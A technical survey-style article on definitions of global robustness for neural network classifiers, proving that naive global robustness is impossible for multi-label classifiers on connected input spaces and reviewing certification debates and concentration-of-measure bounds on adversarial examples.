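# Definitions of global robustness for classifiers, and why the simplest one cannot hold

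## What do local and global robustness mean?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one label from a fixed list. It is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change the label. Researchers study robustness largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that get a different label after a change so slight that a person may not see it. Local robustness requires a stable label around one chosen input, while global robustness requires something similar across the whole input space. No classifier can meet the simplest definition of global robustness if it uses two or more labels on an input space that is all in one piece.

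### Scores, labels and confidence

A neural network that classifies does not produce a label directly. It computes a score for each class, also known as a logit, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network for animal pictures gives one photograph the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The label is cat. The margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, is 1. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

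$$\text{softmax}_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here f_i(x) is the score of class i at input x. For the photograph, the formula gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest value, 0.67, is the network's confidence. It is computed only from the scores, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the network is right 67% of the time.

With two classes, margin and confidence carry the same information. With three or more, the confidence can change while the margin stays the same. If the score for fox rises from 0 to 1, the margin stays at 1 but the confidence drops to 0.58. A guarantee about margins is therefore not quite equivalent to one about confidence.

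Without a tie-breaking rule, a tied input would have two labels or none. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, therefore assigns it the class with the smallest index.

### Distances, balls and boundaries

"Small change" means nothing until someone picks a way to measure distance. Three are common. For inputs x and x′ with coordinates x_i and x′_i (the pixels of an image, say):

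- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(x_i − x′_i)²).
- The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, max |x_i − x′_i|.
- The Hamming distance, often written L0, is the number of coordinates that differ, by however much.

In a 28 by 28 image with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in L∞, 0.28 in L2 and 784 in Hamming distance. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. The ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. This ball is round for L2 and a box for L∞.

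Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a classifier with one numerical feature and two labels, which is small enough to check by hand. They trained it on five inputs: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The learned rule returns label 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 is zero or more. We can treat that expression as the score of label 1, with a constant score of 0 for label 0 and x between 0 and 1. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them. Here it is the single point x ≈ 0.695, where the label switches. In two dimensions the boundary is typically a curve, and in an image space it is a surface of very many dimensions.

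The Lipschitz constant K of a score is the smallest number such that the score never changes by more than K times the change in the input. In the example, K is 0.932, the slope of the line. Dividing a lead in scores by K gives a safe distance, within which the label cannot change. At x = 0.4 the score of label 1 is −0.275, so it has to rise by 0.275 before the label can switch, which requires the input to move by at least 0.275/0.932, or 0.295. The exact constant is hard to find for a deep network, so people use upper bounds on it, which give safe distances that are correct but shorter than the true ones.

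### The two definitions

Write F(x) for the label of x and X for the input space. A classifier is locally robust at a given input x₀ with radius ε if

$$\forall x' \in X:\quad \|x_0 - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x_0)$$

In words, every input in the ball around x₀ has the same label as x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues called this a common definition in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the same form. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) states the condition in terms of scores, requiring the correct class to score strictly higher than every other class throughout the ball.

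Naive global robustness drops the fixed input:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

Naive global robustness means that any two inputs within ε of each other have the same label. This is the same as local robustness at every input. The word "naive" follows Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), who describe the formula as a naive lifting of the local one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

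Neither formula depends on the correct label, so a classifier that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust in both senses. For this reason, people often report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and at which it is proven to be locally robust.

With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier is locally robust at four of its five training inputs. The exception is 0.7, whose ball extends down to 0.6 and so crosses the boundary at 0.695. The naive global property fails because 0.69 and 0.70 are 0.01 apart and have different labels. Shrinking ε does not help, because there are always closer pairs on either side of the boundary. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) called the property "almost impossible" because most networks have adversarial examples. This understates the problem, since better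 training might remove adversarial examples near real data but cannot remove the boundary.

### One run or two

One more run is enough to show that the classifier is not locally robust at 0.7, because the label of 0.7 is already known and any input in its ball with the other label is a counterexample. The naive global property has no fixed reference point, so refuting it takes two runs. For example, label 0 at 0.69 and label 1 at 0.70 together refute it, but neither does alone.

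Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a two-safety property. An ordinary safety property can be refuted by a single run of a system. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, credit Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken with informally defining a two-safety property as a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces", where a trace is the record of one run. Their own term, hyperproperty, covers requirements on sets of runs and was first used in security. For instance, to tell whether a program leaks a secret, one has to compare what it does with different secrets. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists both robustness and information flow among the requirements that cannot be judged from individual runs.

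*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) shows how this applies to classifiers. A run of a network is its input together with the values that each layer computes. The network is deterministic, so the input fixes the whole run, and "for every pair of runs" is equivalent to "for every pair of inputs". Clarkson and Schneider also proved that a two-safety property of one system reduces to an ordinary safety property of two copies running side by side. Verification tools rely on this reduction, but it makes the problem twice as large and leaves neither input fixed.

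### Why certificates for test inputs are not enough

Most verification work still concerns local robustness. Researchers usually try to prove the classifier locally robust at each input in a test set, then report the fraction of inputs for which they succeed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as this fraction. But each proof covers only the ball around one test input, and a new input will usually lie outside all of these balls.

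Katz and colleagues described this drawback in 2017, along with a second one, that someone has to choose an acceptable radius for each input separately. An input deep inside the region of its class should tolerate large changes, while a tiny radius may be acceptable for one near a boundary.

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) argue for global robustness in security applications. The share of certified test inputs is informative if later inputs follow the same distribution as the test set. But the distribution of malware shifts, and an attacker can search for new samples at which the classifier is not robust.

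Even without an attacker, results on one set of inputs may be a poor guide to another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks of one design for each of two tasks, changing only the random seed, and tried to certify each network at 100 test inputs. They then split the inputs in half and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other. Correlations between the halves were above 96% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31% on images of the Martian surface that may or may not show frost. Some of that weakness is probably noise, since the halves are small and the Mars networks mostly differed from one another by only about six certificates in a hundred. But both halves came from a single test set, which makes this an easier test than deployment.

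An alternative to a guarantee in advance is to run the local check on each input as it arrives. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from this idea. It covers unseen inputs, but most checking methods take far longer than the classification itself, and the user still has to decide what to do with an input that fails.

### No agreed meaning

*Global robustness* is a much less settled term than local robustness. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification algorithm of that name, used "global adversarial robustness" for a property that applies to all inputs simultaneously. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, used the term for the mean, over a test set, of the largest safe radius around each input. Chen and colleagues count any statement about all inputs, or all pairs of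 inputs, as a global robustness property. One of theirs is monotonicity, which a classifier can satisfy even if a tiny change to an input changes its label. For example, a detector of hidden cryptocurrency mining must never rate a website as less suspicious because it runs more background processes.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of global robustness and listed several fundamentally different ones. Two papers from 2026 suggest that little has changed. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that a chosen output change by no more than a fixed amount between nearby inputs. One of their motivating examples is a cruise control system, where the output is a control action and there may be no label to preserve. Athavale,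 Teuber and colleagues require the label to stay the same between nearby inputs, but only for predictions made with high confidence, and they offer two versions of this definition.

These are different requirements, and the one-feature classifier shows how far they diverge. With ε = 0.1 throughout:

| Meaning of "global robustness" | A work that uses it | The one-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
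| Any two inputs within ε have the same label | Izza and Marques-Silva | Fails |
| No score changes by more than a set tolerance between inputs within ε | Katz and colleagues | Holds for a tolerance of 0.1, since the largest change is 0.093 |
| An input with confidence above a threshold has the same label as every input within ε | Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Holds for a threshold of 0.6, but protects only inputs below 0.26 |
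| Two inputs within ε never have different labels, but the classifier may decline to give one | Leino and colleagues | Holds if it declines within 0.05 of the boundary, which costs the training input 0.7 its label |
| The mean safe radius over a set of inputs | Ruan and colleagues | About 0.34 over the five training inputs, with no pass or fail |

So calling a classifier "globally robust" without stating the exact guarantee tells the reader very little. The third row also shows how a guarantee can hold too easily. If the threshold rises to 0.7, no input between 0 and 1 qualifies, because the classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.66. A guarantee is vacuous when, as here, it holds only because no input, or almost none, meets its conditions.

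### Notation

The notation also varies between papers. Katz and colleagues use δ for the radius, Fukuda and colleagues use it for the tolerance on outputs, and Chen and colleagues use it for a confidence threshold. From here on, each symbol has one meaning, even where a source uses a different letter.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Perturbation radius: the largest change to an input that the guarantee covers, in a stated norm |
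| η | Score tolerance: the largest change in a score allowed between two inputs within ε of each other |
| τ | Confidence threshold: the confidence above which a prediction falls under the guarantee |
| K | Lipschitz constant: the smallest number such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input |
| ⊥ | Abstention: an extra output by which the classifier declines to give a label |

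## Why can no classifier with two labels keep every label fixed?

Suppose a classifier has naive global robustness with radius ε, and one can get from any input to any other in steps no longer than ε. The label cannot change at any step, so all inputs have the same label. A classifier that uses two labels must therefore violate the requirement somewhere, however well it is trained and however small ε is.

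### The chain proof

Take an input a that the classifier labels "cat" and an input b that it labels "dog". Assume for now that distance means L2 or L∞, and that the input space contains the whole straight line from a to b, as it does for images whose pixels can have any brightness between 0 and 1. Choose a whole number n that is at least ‖a − b‖/ε, and place n + 1 evenly spaced inputs on the line:

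$$x_k = a + \frac{k}{n}(b - a), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n$$

Each input is ‖a − b‖/n away from the next, which is at most ε. The chain starts with an input labeled "cat" and ends with one labeled "dog", so it has a first input whose label is not "cat". The input just before it is labeled "cat". These two inputs are within ε of each other and have different labels, so naive global robustness fails.

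The argument does not depend on how the classifier works. The classifier could be a neural network, a decision tree or a list of rules, and its scores need not be continuous. The argument also holds if other labels appear along the chain. A smaller ε makes the chain longer but does not change the result.

Bisection also finds such a pair quickly. The midpoint between a and b has a different label from at least one end, so the search continues on the half between the midpoint and that end. Each label lookup halves the distance. Two images are never more than 1 apart in L∞, so ten lookups are enough to find two images with different labels less than 0.001 apart.

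If the halving goes on forever, it converges to a single input z, and every ball around z contains inputs with different labels. So z lies on the decision boundary, and the classifier is not locally robust at z for any positive ε. Izza and Marques-Silva prove both results by looking for a point like z on the line between two differently labelled inputs. Athavale and colleagues argue more briefly in their 2026 paper that inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The chain proof needs no boundary, so it still works when inputs come in discrete steps and cannot be arbitrarily close.

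The input space doesn't have to contain straight lines either, as long as it is connected. If a chain from a can reach an input, it can be extended to any other input within ε of that one, so every unreachable input is more than ε away from every reachable one. If there were any unreachable inputs, the space would consist of two pieces with a gap between them, and it would not be connected.

### The exact criterion

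The proof also shows what a classifier would need in order to satisfy the naive property. Call two inputs linked if there is a chain between them in which each input is within ε of the next. This sorts the input space into groups, such that any two inputs in the same group are linked and no input is linked to one in another group. Then:

> Naive global robustness holds with radius ε if and only if the label is constant on every group of linked inputs.

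If the naive property holds, the label stays the same at each step of a chain, so linked inputs have the same label. Conversely, if the label is constant on each group, the naive property holds, because two inputs within ε of each other form a one-step chain and so belong to the same group. A classifier with the naive property can therefore use at most as many labels as there are groups. For every positive ε, a connected space has only one group, which gives the impossibility result again.

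The same reasoning applies to perturbations that are not balls. If a perturbation can turn one input into another, the two must share a label, and so must all inputs linked by a chain of such changes. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) consider perturbations such as brightness changes and occlusion, which covers part of an image. They write that no non-trivial classifier has the naive property for any non-trivial perturbation.

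That is true of balls, but one of their examples shows that it is slightly too strong in general. The perturbation blackens a 3 by 3 square at the centre of an image of a digit. It links only images that agree everywhere outside the square. A classifier that ignores those nine pixels therefore has the naive property, and it can still use all ten digit labels. But if the square can go anywhere, a hundred applications can turn any 28 by 28 image black. Every image is then linked to the black one, so only one label is possible.

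### The one-feature example

The classifier with one feature from the previous section switches from label 0 to label 1 at x = 0.69459459. For ε = 0.1, the inputs 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 form a chain between the training inputs 0.4 and 0.7. Their labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the pair 0.6 and 0.7 violates the naive property. For ε = 0.001, the chain has 300 steps, and the label changes between 0.694 and 0.695.

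Izza and Marques-Silva use this example to show that checking only selected inputs can be misleading. The training input closest to the boundary is 0.7, which is robust only for ε below about 0.0054. The other four are robust to changes of at least 0.29. Someone who tested only the training inputs with ε = 0.005 would find the classifier robust at all of them, even though it isn't robust at 0.69459459 for any positive ε.

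Better training could reduce only one of these two weaknesses. The radius at 0.7 is small because of where training put the boundary. Moving the boundary to 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, would give both inputs a radius of almost 0.15, which is nearly 28 times the current radius at 0.7. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different labels, both locally robust with radius ε, must be more than 2ε apart, so no classifier that separates these inputs can give both a radius of 0.15 or more. The failure at the boundary would remain, but at 0.55.

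### Apparent ways out

The naive property can still hold for a classifier with several labels if the inputs fall into several groups or if an input can have more than one label.

Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255. If ε is smaller than that, no two different images are within ε of each other. Each image then forms its own group, and every classifier has the naive property, but the guarantee is vacuous because it compares each image only with itself. Once ε reaches 1/255, one can turn any image into any other by changing one pixel by one level at a time, so again no classifier that uses both labels can have the property. The radii researchers study are well above this limit. For example, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, compare image classifiers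 at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 36 grid steps.

Under **Hamming distance**, the smallest change is 1, so the property is again vacuous when ε is below 1. With ε = 1, one can turn any input into any other by changing one feature at a time, provided every input along the way is valid. For a 28 by 28 image, this takes at most 784 steps. Some encodings don't allow such single-feature changes. If a table records a person's region as a row of zeros with a single 1, changing the region alters two coordinates, so ε must be at least 2 to link inputs from different regions.

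An input space can also have real gaps. Athavale and colleagues (2024) put two different values of a categorical feature at distance 1. Consider a loan classifier that sees an applicant's income and employment status, and let the distance between two applicants be the largest difference in any feature. With ε below 1, applicants with different employment status are never linked, while applicants with the same status are linked through all the incomes in between. The classifier then has the naive property exactly when its decision depends on employment status alone, so it can use several labels but must ignore income. Athavale and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier verification methods, which they note addressed only fairness, not robustness. Those methods compared only inputs with equal categorical features, and under that rule continuous features alone can never produce two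 classes.

Gaps between regions of data are more promising, since they may separate inputs from different classes by a large distance. Using these gaps requires specifying which inputs count as data.

Instead of fixing one ε for all inputs, a definition could require only that each input have a ball of some size around it in which the label is constant. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, build a logic on a notion of this kind, in which a classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point. This still can't hold everywhere, because the input z from the halving argument has no such neighbourhood, but the exceptions are much rarer. With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier is not locally robust at any input from about 0.595 to 0.795, whereas with a free radius it fails only at 0.69459459. The drawback is that the guarantee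 no longer covers perturbations of any stated size, so an input that tolerates a change of only one billionth would count as robust.

So far every input has had exactly one label. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) also considers a more lenient definition that allows ties. Under this definition, a classifier is robust at an input if one class has the highest score, alone or tied, throughout the ball around that input. Wurm remarks that a classifier can then use two classes and be robust at every input, but only if their regions are separated by a strip where either class can be chosen.

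Wurm's example has one input x and two scores. The second score is 1 − f₁(x), and the first is

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -1 \\ x + 1 & -1 \le x \le -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ x & \tfrac12 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The paper prints the fourth line as x − 1, which must be a misprint, because it would give f₁ two different values at x = ½ (½ and −½) and two different values at x = 1. If the line is x instead, the pieces agree where they meet. Class 2 has the higher score below −½, class 1 has the higher score above ½, and the two are tied in between.

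Wurm describes the function as robust everywhere with radius 1. This is right if one compares inputs in pairs, because inputs that belong only to class 1 are always more than 1 away from inputs that belong only to class 2, so any two inputs within 1 of each other share a possible class. But Wurm's formal definition concerns whole balls, and the ball of radius 1 around 0 contains both −0.75, where only class 2 is possible, and 0.75, where only class 1 is. For whole balls, the largest radius that works everywhere is ½.

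The example does not contradict the chain proof, which relies on equality being transitive, so that if each label equals the next, the first equals the last. Sharing a possible class is not transitive. In Wurm's example, −0.6 shares a class with 0, and 0 shares one with 0.6, but −0.6 and 0.6 share none. The impossibility applies again once a tie-breaking rule gives each input a single label. For instance, if all ties are assigned to class 1, −0.51 and −0.5 have different labels. Wurm calls functions like the one in the example very artificial and unlikely to result from ordinary training, since two scores would have to be exactly equal over a whole region.

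### Does the result make certification futile?

Izza and Marques-Silva draw much stronger conclusions from their propositions. In their 2023 version, they call efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile". They also discuss VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools that began in 2020. Its organisers sample inputs at random from existing datasets, and Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that any finding that a network is robust is "necessarily incorrect". In the version published in 2025, they softened "necessarily futile" to "can be ineffective" but kept their claim about VNN-COMP.

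The 2023 version supports these conclusions with experiments on 13 binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only a few values, which makes them easier for automated reasoning tools to analyse. Eight classified MNIST digits and five classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, the researchers encoded two copies as one logical problem and used a solver to search for two inputs within ε of each other that had different labels. They set ε to the smallest value that allows any change, which was one pixel in Hamming distance and one step of the pixel grid in L∞. The solver found a counterexample for all 13 networks under both distances. Most searches took a few seconds, and the longest took 158 seconds.

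The researchers point out that these searches were certain to find a counterexample. One had to exist because each network uses more than one label and ε was large enough to link the inputs. The experiments measure how fast the solver finds one. Some of the radii were also large. On MNIST, one grid step was 0.61 of the brightness range, and L∞ allows every pixel to change by that much at once, which is enough to turn one digit into another.

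The 2025 version reports a similar test on five ordinary networks, using the verification tool Marabou. Marabou found counterexamples for three of them, even at ε = 0.001, and reached its one-hour time limit on the other two, both convolutional networks, at ε = 0.1. The timeouts don't suggest that those two are more robust. If their pixels range from 0 to 1, one could find a counterexample by taking any two images with different labels and halving the distance between them four times.

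The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about VNN-COMP does not follow from it. The negation of "the classifier is robust at every input" is "there is an input at which it is not robust". Izza and Marques-Silva go from this to the claim that "no ML model is (locally) robust", which would be true only if "robust" meant robust at every input. A verification tool in the competition checks only the ball around one particular input. A tool that certifies the one-feature classifier at 0.4 with ε = 0.1 is correct, even if the classifier is not robust at 0.69459459.

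Izza and Marques-Silva base their case against certification in general on a definition from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Under this definition, a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is constant "within some set around" that input. They translate this into the naive property with a single ε for all inputs, although the original wording leaves the size of the set open. Even if the size can vary, no ball works for inputs on the boundary, so they are right that nothing satisfies the definition as written. But this problem with the wording is easy to fix.

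Mangal and colleagues give a definition that avoids this problem. They define a certifier as a procedure that takes an input and returns 1 or 0. A certifier is sound if the classifier is locally robust at every input for which the certifier returns 1. This condition covers all inputs, and a certifier can satisfy it for a classifier with many labels because it can return 0, as it must near a boundary.

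They agree with part of the criticism, though, and observe that researchers often leave it unclear what certification implies about a classifier as a whole. For verified robust accuracy, they give a guarantee about averages. Suppose inputs come from a fixed distribution, inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and the true label never changes within ε of an input that can occur. Then no attacker who changes inputs by at most ε can push the classifier's expected accuracy below its verified robust accuracy, which can be estimated from a test set, with some sampling error. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is not robust at some inputs, because those inputs only lower its verified robust accuracy.

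Izza and Marques-Silva anticipated an appeal to distributions and raised three objections to it. The first two, both fair, are that researchers infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of the input space and that an unlikely input can still occur. The third is that automated reasoning tools treat every input in a ball as possible, even when the distribution would exclude it. This makes a certificate stronger, because if all inputs in the ball have the same label, so do the ones that can occur. The third objection matters only when certification fails, since the counterexample may be an input that would never occur.

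In a footnote to the 2025 version, Izza and Marques-Silva also complain that "certification" normally means formally stating that something is correct, which tests on a sample of inputs do not do. This is a fair point about usage, since a "certified classifier" is usually just one with a good score on a test set.

### What can be changed

A guarantee that covers unseen inputs requires a weaker definition than the naive one. The chain proof shows that the weaker definition must remove some links from the chain, let differences build up along it, or allow a break. Five parts of the naive definition can be changed to do this.

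- **The domain.** The requirement can apply to fewer inputs, so that chains between different labels have gaps. One option is to keep only regions where data occur. Another, in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), is to compare only the inputs that a classifier actually receives while in use. Every globally robust classifier passes this test, but one that passes may still fail on inputs it has not yet received.
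- **The condition.** Being within ε can be one condition among several. Athavale and colleagues add their confidence threshold, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin in a similar way. A chain can then change its label where confidence is low.
- **The conclusion.** A tolerance η on outputs, as in the definition of Fukuda and colleagues, can replace equal labels. Small changes can then add up. Over a chain of 100 steps, a score may move by as much as 100η, which can be enough to change the label.
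- **The set of outputs.** The classifier can be allowed to abstain. Leino and colleagues count ⊥ as compatible with every label, so a chain may run from "cat" through ⊥ to "dog" without a violation.
- **The word "every".** The requirement can hold for most inputs instead of all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this type, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn input has no differently labelled input within ε. A break in the chain then lowers the score, by an amount that depends on how likely the inputs near the boundary are.

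## How much of the input space lies too close to a boundary?

The chain proof shows only that at least one pair of nearby inputs has different labels. Nearly every input could still be locally robust if the classifier's boundary lay where inputs almost never fall. Whether this is possible depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the inputs of the one-feature classifier were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 20% of them would lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Moving the boundary to 0.01 would cut this to 11%, but the classifier would then give label 0 to only 1% of inputs.

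For several standard distributions, when inputs have many features, any boundary that divides them fairly evenly has a large share of them close to it, whatever its shape. Adding features leaves less room to place such a boundary away from most inputs.

### Isoperimetry and concentration

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) starts its explanation with the oldest isoperimetric inequality, which is about shapes in the plane. Among all shapes with the same area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. The perimeter determines how much area a thin border adds to a shape, so the disc also gains the least area. A disc of area 1 has a perimeter of about 3.54 and a square of area 1 has a perimeter of 4, so a border 0.01 wide adds about 0.035 to the disc's area and 0.040 to the square's.

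For robustness, the size of a set is measured by its probability instead of its area. The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, contains every input within ε of some input in A. If A is the set of all inputs that a classifier labels "dog", then the inputs in A_ε but not in A are exactly those with another label that a perturbation of size ε or less can change to "dog". An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability A_ε can have for a given probability of A. It holds for sets of any shape, so it applies to every classifier.

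For some distributions this minimum is close to 1 even when ε is small, so almost all the probability lies within ε of any set that holds half of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) describes it with a concentration function α(ε), the largest probability that can remain outside A_ε when A has probability at least one half. The faster α(ε) falls towards zero as ε grows, the more concentrated the distribution is.

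### The Gaussian case

Suppose an input has n coordinates, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and distance means L2. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, is

$$P(A) = \Phi(a) \;\Rightarrow\; P(A_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi(a + \varepsilon)$$

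The sets that grow least are half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the set of inputs whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a), and expanding it by ε moves its boundary to a + ε.

Now take a classifier with two labels, each given to half of the inputs. The "dog" region has probability Φ(0), so its expansion has probability at least Φ(ε), and at least Φ(ε) − ½ of that lies in the "cat" region. The same holds with the labels swapped. Adding the two parts gives

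$$P(\text{within } \varepsilon \text{ of the other label}) \;\ge\; 2\Phi(\varepsilon) - 1$$

At ε = 1 this is about 68%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate attains the minimum, so the bound cannot be improved.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but n determines how small a change of 1 is relative to an input. The typical length of an input is about √n, or 28 for an MNIST image with its 784 pixels. A change of 1 is then less than 4% of the typical length, but it can change the label of two inputs in three. If ε is instead fixed at 1% of the typical length, at least 22% of inputs lie near the boundary in 784 dimensions. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, at least 99.99% do.

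The minimum also depends on how the classifier divides inputs among its labels. Fawzi and colleagues show that it rises with the number of equally likely classes. With ten such classes, at least 89% of inputs lie within a distance of 1 of a point with a different label. If one label covers 99% of inputs and a second covers the other 1%, the minimum falls to about 9%. A classifier can therefore keep most inputs away from its boundary by nearly always returning the same label.

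The choice of norm also matters. The bound holds for L∞ too, because inputs within ε in L2 are also within ε in L∞. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that a half-space defined by a single coordinate still grows least. But an L∞ radius of 1 allows every coordinate to move by a full standard deviation, so a perturbation can be as long as the input itself, and it is hardly surprising that 68% of inputs can change label.

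### What a gap costs

Some repairs let a classifier leave a gap between its labels, for instance by abstaining there. The same inequality gives the smallest possible probability of that gap. Let A and B be the regions with the two labels, each with probability p = Φ(a), and suppose every input in A is more than ε away from every input in B. Then A_ε does not meet B, so its probability is at most 1 − p. This gives

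$$\Phi(a + \varepsilon) \le P(A_\varepsilon) \le 1 - \Phi(a) = \Phi(-a)$$

Hence a + ε ≤ −a, which means a ≤ −ε/2. Each labelled region has probability at most Φ(−ε/2), and what remains for the gap is

$$1 - 2p \;\ge\; 2\Phi(\varepsilon/2) - 1$$

At ε = 1 this is about 38%. A classifier reaches the minimum by abstaining whenever the first coordinate is between −½ and ½.

| ε | Share of typical length in 784 dimensions | Least probability within ε of the other label | Least probability of a gap |
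|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 68% | 38% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 95% | 68% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 99.7% | 87% |

The gap takes up less of the input space because it only has to be ε wide, while the inputs within ε of a boundary form a strip 2ε wide. If a definition forbids two inputs within ε of each other from having different labels but allows either to have none, at least 38% of the input space must go unlabeled. The confidence guarantee that Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024 requires every input within ε of another label to be below the confidence threshold, which brings the minimum back to 68%.

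### Spheres and cubes

Images are not Gaussian noise, so it matters how far these results extend to other distributions. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) study inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and inputs in a cube, where each pixel has a value between 0 and 1. They let each class have its own distribution and assume that its density never exceeds some fixed limit.

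On the sphere, take a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the surface. Let V be the highest density of that class divided by the density of an even spread over the sphere. For a random input from the class, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it or gives another label to some point within ε is at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

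Here ε is a distance along the sphere's surface. The proof resembles the Gaussian one. The inputs without label c cover at least half of the sphere, so expanding that set by ε covers nearly all of it, and only a tiny area remains for inputs that are both correct and safe. The share of the class's inputs in that area is at most the area times the highest density.

For a class spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2, and in 784 dimensions the formula gives at least 97% at ε = 0.1. If the class occupies only a millionth of the surface, with V equal to a million, the formula still gives 90% at ε = 0.2.

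The L2 bound for the cube has the same form, with U for the highest density of the class:

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The original theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is a misprint and that the proof gives −πε². With the corrected exponent, if a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, at least 98% of its inputs are mislabelled or within distance 1 of an input that the classifier labels differently. For comparison, opposite corners of a 784-dimensional cube are 28 apart. For Hamming distance, Shafahi and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 1 − 2U·exp(−ε²/n). For the same class, this means that at least 92% of inputs are mislabelled or can be given another label by changing at most 56 of their 784 pixels.

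The result for L∞ is much weaker, and a better proof could barely strengthen it. Suppose images are spread evenly over the cube and a classifier checks only whether one particular pixel is brighter than ½. An image is within 0.1 of the boundary if that pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20% of images in any number of dimensions. The isoperimetric inequality for the cube gives a minimum of 19.8%, so this rule is almost optimal. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses L∞, often with radii well below 0.1.

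### Theorems about errors

Other results measure the distance to the nearest mistake, not to the nearest change of label. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues study a task with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from an inner input to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

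In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% therefore puts the average input within about 0.10 of an error. Doubling this distance would require cutting the error rate to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million examples and found no errors among 20 million test inputs. An attack that searched along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

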